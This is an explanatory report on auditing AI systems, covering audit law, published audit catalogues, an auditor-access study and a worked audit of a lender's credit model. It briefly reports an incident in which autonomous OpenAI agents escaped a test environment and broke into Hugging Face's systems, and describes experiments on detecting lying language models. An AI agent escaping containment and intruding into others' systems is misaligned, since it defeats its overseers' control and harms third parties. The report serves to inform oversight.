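Once a system is on the market, Article 74 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that deal with discrimination, can obtain documents through these authorities.

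The AI Office supervises AI built into very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Under the 2026 amendments, it can order companies to keep data, explain their systems and provide access to them. It can also inspect their premises in the EU and appoint independent auditors. Companies that resist face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

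The penalty for failing to explain a decision depends on who supervises the company. The EU AI Act's main list of fines does not include Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, so any penalty for an ordinary lender depends on national law. The AI Office, however, can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The value of these audits will depend partly on their criteria. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer that promised little could pass easily. Goodman and Trehu found this weakness in Google's privacy assessments. The audits' value will also depend on access, since an auditor who sees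 only the published reports can do little more than the public can.

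## How auditors test each criterion

Many laws set requirements without specifying how to test them. DRCF's *Algorithmic audit* describes three kinds of audit work: checking an organisation's documents, testing a system's outputs, and inspecting its inner workings. Each of the five criteria requires a different mix of these. An auditor can often test openness just by trying to download something, but has to run a system again to test reproducibility and look inside it to judge interpretability.

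Two published catalogues set out procedures in some detail. One is Fraunhofer's and the other comes from a group of national audit offices.

### Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue

In their catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues take an assessor through four steps. For the lender's refusal letters, these might go as follows:

1. **Risk analysis.** The assessor asks what could go wrong. Applicants might receive false reasons and spend years fixing the wrong problem.
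2. **Targets.** The lender sets a goal that someone can check, such as "at least 90% of letters name the factor that lowered the score most".
3. **Measures.** The lender lists what it does to reach the target, and tests whether it works.
4. **Overall argument.** The lender argues from this evidence that it has met the target, and the assessor judges whether the argument holds.

The amount of work depends on whether the assessor rates the possible damage as low, medium or high. Poretschkin and colleagues give a medium rating to a system that handles customers' credit queries, where an opaque model makes it harder to answer them satisfactorily. The rating is high if a lack of transparency would break the law, so a system used by a lender with a legal duty to give reasons should be rated high.

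The developer has to propose and justify a pass mark. The catalogue contains no universal ones, because a threshold that suits one system may be far too strict or too lax for another. This makes the catalogue usable for both X-ray software and credit scores, but two lenders could both pass after setting themselves very different targets.

Each measure needs documents, a test report, a process description, or some combination of these. Tests of explanations cover fidelity and stability, and include studies with participants who know roughly as much as the real audience. Poretschkin and colleagues also recommend a sanity check of whether the explanations change when the model does. For the lender, someone could shuffle the records of who repaid, retrain the model on the shuffled data, and explain the same applications again.

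For interpretability, a developer that uses an opaque model must document which models it considered and why it did not choose a readable one. For reproducibility, the developer must keep versions of the weights and the training data, and log inputs and outputs. If the system uses random numbers, the developer may also have to save the settings used to generate them.

A system can pass despite a gap. The assessor judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether closing the gap would cause trouble elsewhere, for instance by helping attackers. A system can also pass before it goes into use, when many of the processes exist only as plans, so a later audit would have to check that the developer carried them out.

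### The national audit offices' catalogue

National audit offices check how governments spend money and run public services. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint guide to auditing machine learning. Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first internationally agreed guide on the subject. Brazil's office has since joined them in producing a catalogue and a tool that helps auditors collect evidence. According to the UK's National Audit Office, the catalogue covers governance, data, model development, evaluation before use, change control, and monitoring in live operation.

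These audit offices begin by examining the organisation more than the algorithm. An auditor might ask whether an agency had a clear goal for its AI system, or who will maintain the model once the consultants leave. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns that developers often focus on numerical performance measures and neglect compliance, transparency and fairness.

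Beckstrom explains in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that auditors do not always need highly specialised knowledge if the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model. That condition may be hard to meet. Twelve European audit offices examined their governments' readiness for AI, and the National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) reports that a shortage of specialists is holding back the public sector's plans.

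Beckstrom, who works for Norway's audit office, suggests that a knowledgeable auditor can test reproducibility by reviewing the documents, including the code and the records of hardware and software. This review takes little effort and can find missing records, but it cannot show that running the code again gives the same results. As the sepsis audit showed, some problems appear only when someone runs the code, so an auditor who has the materials should run at least part of it.

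Beckstrom's advice on opaque models is more demanding. The agency should justify its choice of an opaque model, and the auditor can train other models on the same task to test that justification.

| Criterion | Fraunhofer's catalogue | The audit offices' guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Covered, but the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI comes under "autonomy and control" | Covered mainly through documentation and governance |
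| Explainability | Covered in depth, with tests of fidelity and understanding | Partly covered: the agency justifies a model that is hard to explain |
| Interpretability | Covered: the developer justifies not using a readable model | Partly covered: the auditor can compare the model with others |
| Reproducibility | Covered: saved versions, logs and random settings | Covered: records of code, hardware and software |
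| Openness | Not one of its six main headings | Not one of its six main areas |

An auditor judging openness therefore has to use outside criteria, such as those in the Open Source AI Definition or the Model Openness Framework.

### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit compared nine government algorithms with a set of basic requirements in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The government had no such set, so the court had drawn one up in 2021 after consulting many public bodies.

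Three algorithms met all the requirements and six did not.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Met all requirements |
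| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether foreign nationals have already registered | Outsourced without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| Identity data office | Assesses the quality of passport photos | Outsourced in the same way, and unable to verify the results itself |
| Enterprise agency | Helps decide on COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
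| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social insurance bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Weak IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone without permission could have altered or deleted records, and an auditor could not then rely on those records to check an old decision.

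Most of these were ordinary management failures. The police could have checked for bias without making their system open or readable, and the IT weaknesses would have been just as serious in a simple program. The passport case is the most closely related to the five criteria. The office could not independently verify that its algorithm judged photos correctly, so it had to trust its supplier, and a fault could have led to discrimination without the office noticing.

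The auditors chose systems with a large effect on the public or a high risk of irresponsible use, and they wanted a mixture of types and policy areas. Because the nine algorithms were not a random sample, the result does not mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail.

The responsible state secretary acted on the findings immediately, but the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. It also warned agencies against assuming that they can avoid risk by switching an algorithm off. When the social insurance bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

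### What each kind of access lets an auditor establish

The passport office could not check its own system, and auditors can be in the same position. Cen and Alur compare what auditors can learn from different parts of an AI system. Their analysis applies to the lender as follows.

| What the auditor can see | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether some groups are missing, and where the records came from | How the finished model treats anyone |
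| Training procedure | What the developer told the model to optimise, and how it chose between versions | How the finished model treats anyone |
| Structure without weights | Which inputs the model expects, and how the parts connect | Any applicant's score |
| Outputs of the finished model | How it responds to any application, including invented ones | How it calculates the score, and why the developer built it that way |
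| Weights of the finished model | All of the above about its behaviour, plus its internal calculations | Why the developer built it that way |

The structure alone can be informative. When X, formerly Twitter, published the structure of its recommendation system, people learned that half of the posts it showed users came from accounts those users followed. The lender's auditor could use the same kind of information to learn that the model takes yearly income as input.

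Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model, because the other materials do not determine how it behaves. Queries also let an auditor use the same test on different models and try cases that have not come up yet. But Cen and Alur do not think queries are always enough, because queries reveal nothing about the developer's intentions or working practices.

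An auditor can query a model to find out whether changing a postcode changes a decision, but needs the weights to judge whether someone can follow how the model works.

### Access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one resource can make up for another. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much of the audited model it could see, and how many queries or transcripts it had.

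In one task, the artificial auditors estimated the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's average predictions for two groups. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditors were reasonably large. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the outputs, so the main difficulty is getting enough of them.

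In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The developer chose an input that reversed the decision but looked plausible. Auditors who saw only a yes or no scored 0.50 on average, where 1 is perfect, which is no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to the average, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

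Suppose the vendor runs the lender's model on its own servers and returns only "approve" or "refuse". An auditor could send thousands of applications and precisely estimate how the answers differ between groups, but the vendor might have replaced some of the model's answers. Collecting more answers would not solve this problem, so the auditor would do better to run the model on a computer that the vendor does not control.

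The last task was to spot lies told by four language models. With access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts, the auditors scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With both, they scored 0.98. But auditors with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had. A lie detector that does well in a demonstration may therefore be unreliable on a new system.

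These results suggest which resources matter for which task, but not how many queries a real audit needs. The first two experiments used very small models, and better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

However good the access, auditors usually see only a sample of a system's behaviour. Cen and Alur therefore treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a standard statistical method for drawing conclusions from limited evidence. They write the requirement as

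g(f) ≤ 0

where f is the system and g measures how far it exceeds the limit. If the lender may give a different decision on no more than 5% of reruns, g is the true share of different decisions minus 5%. The system complies if g is zero or less.

The auditor then has to choose whether to presume that the system complies or that it doesn't, which works like the burden of proof in a court. A system presumed to comply passes unless the evidence against it is strong, while one presumed not to comply fails unless the evidence in its favour is strong.

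The choice of presumption affects how willing companies are to hand over records. A lender presumed compliant has little reason to do so, because a lack of evidence works in its favour. For example, if 5% of its decisions would change on a rerun and the auditor can rerun only 20, the chance of seeing no changes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A lender presumed non-compliant has a reason to supply enough records to prove its case.

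The auditor also has to decide how much risk of error to accept. Under a presumption of compliance, a tolerance of 5% means the auditor will wrongly fail at most one compliant system in 20. A good test keeps this rate low while catching as many non-compliant systems as possible.

Cen and Alur use this framework to criticise New York City's rules on hiring tools, which call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but do not state what auditors should presume. Statistical significance can count against a presumption but cannot confirm it. If auditors presume that a hiring tool is fair, and it is, collecting more data will not produce a significant finding that it is fair.

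If an auditor runs five independent hypothesis tests, each at a 5% significance level, a company that complies with every requirement still has a 23% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). The tests also concern rates, so they cannot show whether the model treated a particular applicant reasonably.

### Assurance levels

Statistics cannot show whether the records were genuine, so readers also need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. The four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe this.

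They recommend the lowest level, AAL-1, as a starting point for developers of frontier AI, and regard it as the best that auditors achieved in practice in early 2026. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. At that level, auditors get more private information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company.

An investigation in 2026 shows how narrow outside scrutiny can be. It followed an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Readers can still learn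 from such a report, but they should not treat it as a general verdict on the company.

Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for frontier developers, but any auditor could use the idea. The lender's auditor could state, for each opinion, whether it is based on the lender's statements, on records the auditor checked, or on tests the auditor ran.

### A worked audit of the lender's model

Suppose the lender has bought a credit model from a vendor and hires an outside auditor. The model adds up the results of 600 decision trees, which use 40 facts about each applicant. The audit covers version 4 of the model, with its serving software and letters, as the lender used them for personal loans in 2025. The auditor gets the weights, the logs and the letters, and runs the model on a separate computer. The vendor does not provide its training data or code, so the audit does not cover whether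 anyone could repeat the training.

The auditor and the lender fix the requirements before any testing. The figures here are invented.

| Criterion | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Check 200 applicants' files for the notice about the model, then compare the notice with what the model uses | At least 95% received it, and it contains no false statements |
| Explainability | Compare 300 refusal letters with the model's behaviour, and ask 60 people what a letter means | At least 90% name the main reason, and at least 70% of readers understand it |
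| Interpretability | Ask an analyst to work out a score from the model itself | Ten minutes per applicant, with a plain meaning for every input |
| Reproducibility | Rerun 500 past decisions | No more than 5% differ |
| Openness | Ask an unconnected researcher to obtain and rerun the lender's published accuracy test | Every step works, and the researcher may publish the result |

Each percentage comes from a sample, so the auditor calculates a 95% interval, a range that would contain the true figure in about 95% of such samples. The lender passes only if the whole interval meets the limit, which puts the burden of proof on the lender.

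**Transparency.** The notice reached 198 of the 200 applicants (99%, with a confidence interval of about 96% to 99.7%), so it passes on delivery. But it says that the model does not use postcodes, and according to the logs, the serving software sends them to the model. The auditor runs 300 applications twice on the same day, changing only the postcode the second time. The scores differ for 190 of them, so the notice is false.

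**Explainability.** The auditor wants to know which factor lowered each refused applicant's score most. For each of the 300 applications, the auditor replaces one fact at a time with the typical value for approved applicants, reruns the model, and notes which change raises the score most. Shapley attributions might give a different answer, so the parties chose this method in advance.

The letter names the same factor in 285 cases (95%, with an interval of about 92% to 97%). In the study of readers, 51 of 60 people correctly identify the main reason (85%, with an interval of about 74% to 92%). Both results pass. However, the true main factor is the postcode in 11 of the 15 wrong letters. The letters never mention postcodes, so these errors are not random.

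**Interpretability.** The model clearly fails this criterion. An analyst who needs 20 seconds to follow one tree would take three hours and 20 minutes to follow all 600, and three of the inputs are blends of other figures that nobody at the lender can explain.

The vendor says a simpler model would be much less accurate. To check this, the auditor builds a points table from the lender's older loans and tries both models on 5,000 newer ones. The vendor's model gets 590 wrong (11.8%) and the table gets 605 wrong (12.1%). The accuracy argument looks weak, at least for these loans.

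**Reproducibility.** The auditor draws 500 decisions at random from the 2025 logs and reruns them, and nine differ. The observed rate p is 9/500, or 1.8%. A common formula for the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.018 and n = 500, this becomes

(0.02184 ± 0.01227) ÷ 1.00768

which gives a range of about 0.95% to 3.4%. The whole range is below 5%, so the lender passes.

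If the limit were 1%, the lender could not show that it meets the limit, because the interval includes 1%. The auditor could not show a breach either. If the true rate were exactly 1%, nine or more differences would appear in about 7% of such samples, which is too often to reject a presumption of compliance at a 5% tolerance. The lender would therefore pass if the auditor presumed compliance and fail if the auditor presumed non-compliance.

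A larger sample would help. With 500 decisions, a single difference would put the top of the interval at about 1.1%, so the lender could have met the 1% limit by this method only if all 500 had matched.

The auditor also looks into the nine cases. In six, the applicant left a field blank, and the serving software filled it with an average that has since changed. The lender could prevent this by logging the filled-in value.

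**Openness.** The lender promises in its policy that anyone may check its published accuracy figures. A researcher with no connection to the audit downloads the test code and a file of scores and repayment outcomes that contains no personal details. The researcher gets the same accuracy figures as the lender published and confirms that the licence allows publication. The lender passes, although its model remains secret.

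### Five opinions

The auditor gives a separate opinion on each criterion, using the three grades from the EU's platform rules.

- **Transparency: negative.** The lender gave applicants a false statement about postcodes. It should correct the notice and tell those who received it.
- **Explainability: positive with comments.** Most letters name the right reason and readers understand them, but the letters must be able to cite postcodes.
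- **Interpretability: negative.** Nobody can work out a score by hand in a reasonable time. The lender should consider a points table.
- **Reproducibility: positive with comments.** Past decisions meet the 5% limit. The audit does not establish that they meet a 1% limit, or that anyone could repeat the training.
- **Openness: positive.** This covers only the materials behind the published accuracy figures.

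### How such an audit can mislead

The easiest mistake is to check documents only against other documents. The lender's notice, the vendor's model card and the technical documentation might all state that the model ignores postcodes because someone copied the statement from one to the next. A reviewer would find them consistent without learning whether the statement is true. A checklist from the EU's data protection board (EDPB, 2024) starts with a model card and a map of the system, then covers possible sources of bias, and ends with bias testing. That order is sensible, but an auditor who runs out of time halfway through will not have tested the system. Poretschkin and colleagues accordingly give more weight to tests that an independent assessor runs than to results that the developer supplies.

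Logs can also be incomplete. If the serving software crashes on some applications and never logs them, a random sample of the logs will miss those failures. The auditor can compare the number of logged decisions with the number of applications the lender received, as recorded by a different department.

The vendor could also give the auditor a different model from the one in use. Rerunning old decisions offers some protection, since a substitute's decisions would probably differ from the logged ones more than 1.8% of the time. A better check would be to compare a digital fingerprint of the auditor's copy with one taken from the live system.

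Even an accurate average can hide a problem in a small group. If all nine changed decisions concerned self-employed applicants, and the sample included only 60 of them, the rate for that group would be 15%. The auditor should look for such patterns, but anyone who searches through enough groups will eventually find one that looks bad by chance, so the auditor should test any suspicious pattern on a new sample.

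A loose limit can also make a pass sound better than it is. If the lender makes 20,000 decisions a year, a 5% limit would allow 1,000 of them to change on a rerun. Readers can judge the result only if the report gives the limit and the reason for it.

Finally, an opinion can go out of date when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. In the lender's case, the opinions should lapse when it installs version 5, changes the serving software or rewrites its letters. Some findings would be quick to renew, since the auditor could rerun the same 500 applications overnight. The study of readers would take longer, but the lender would need to repeat it only if the letters changed.
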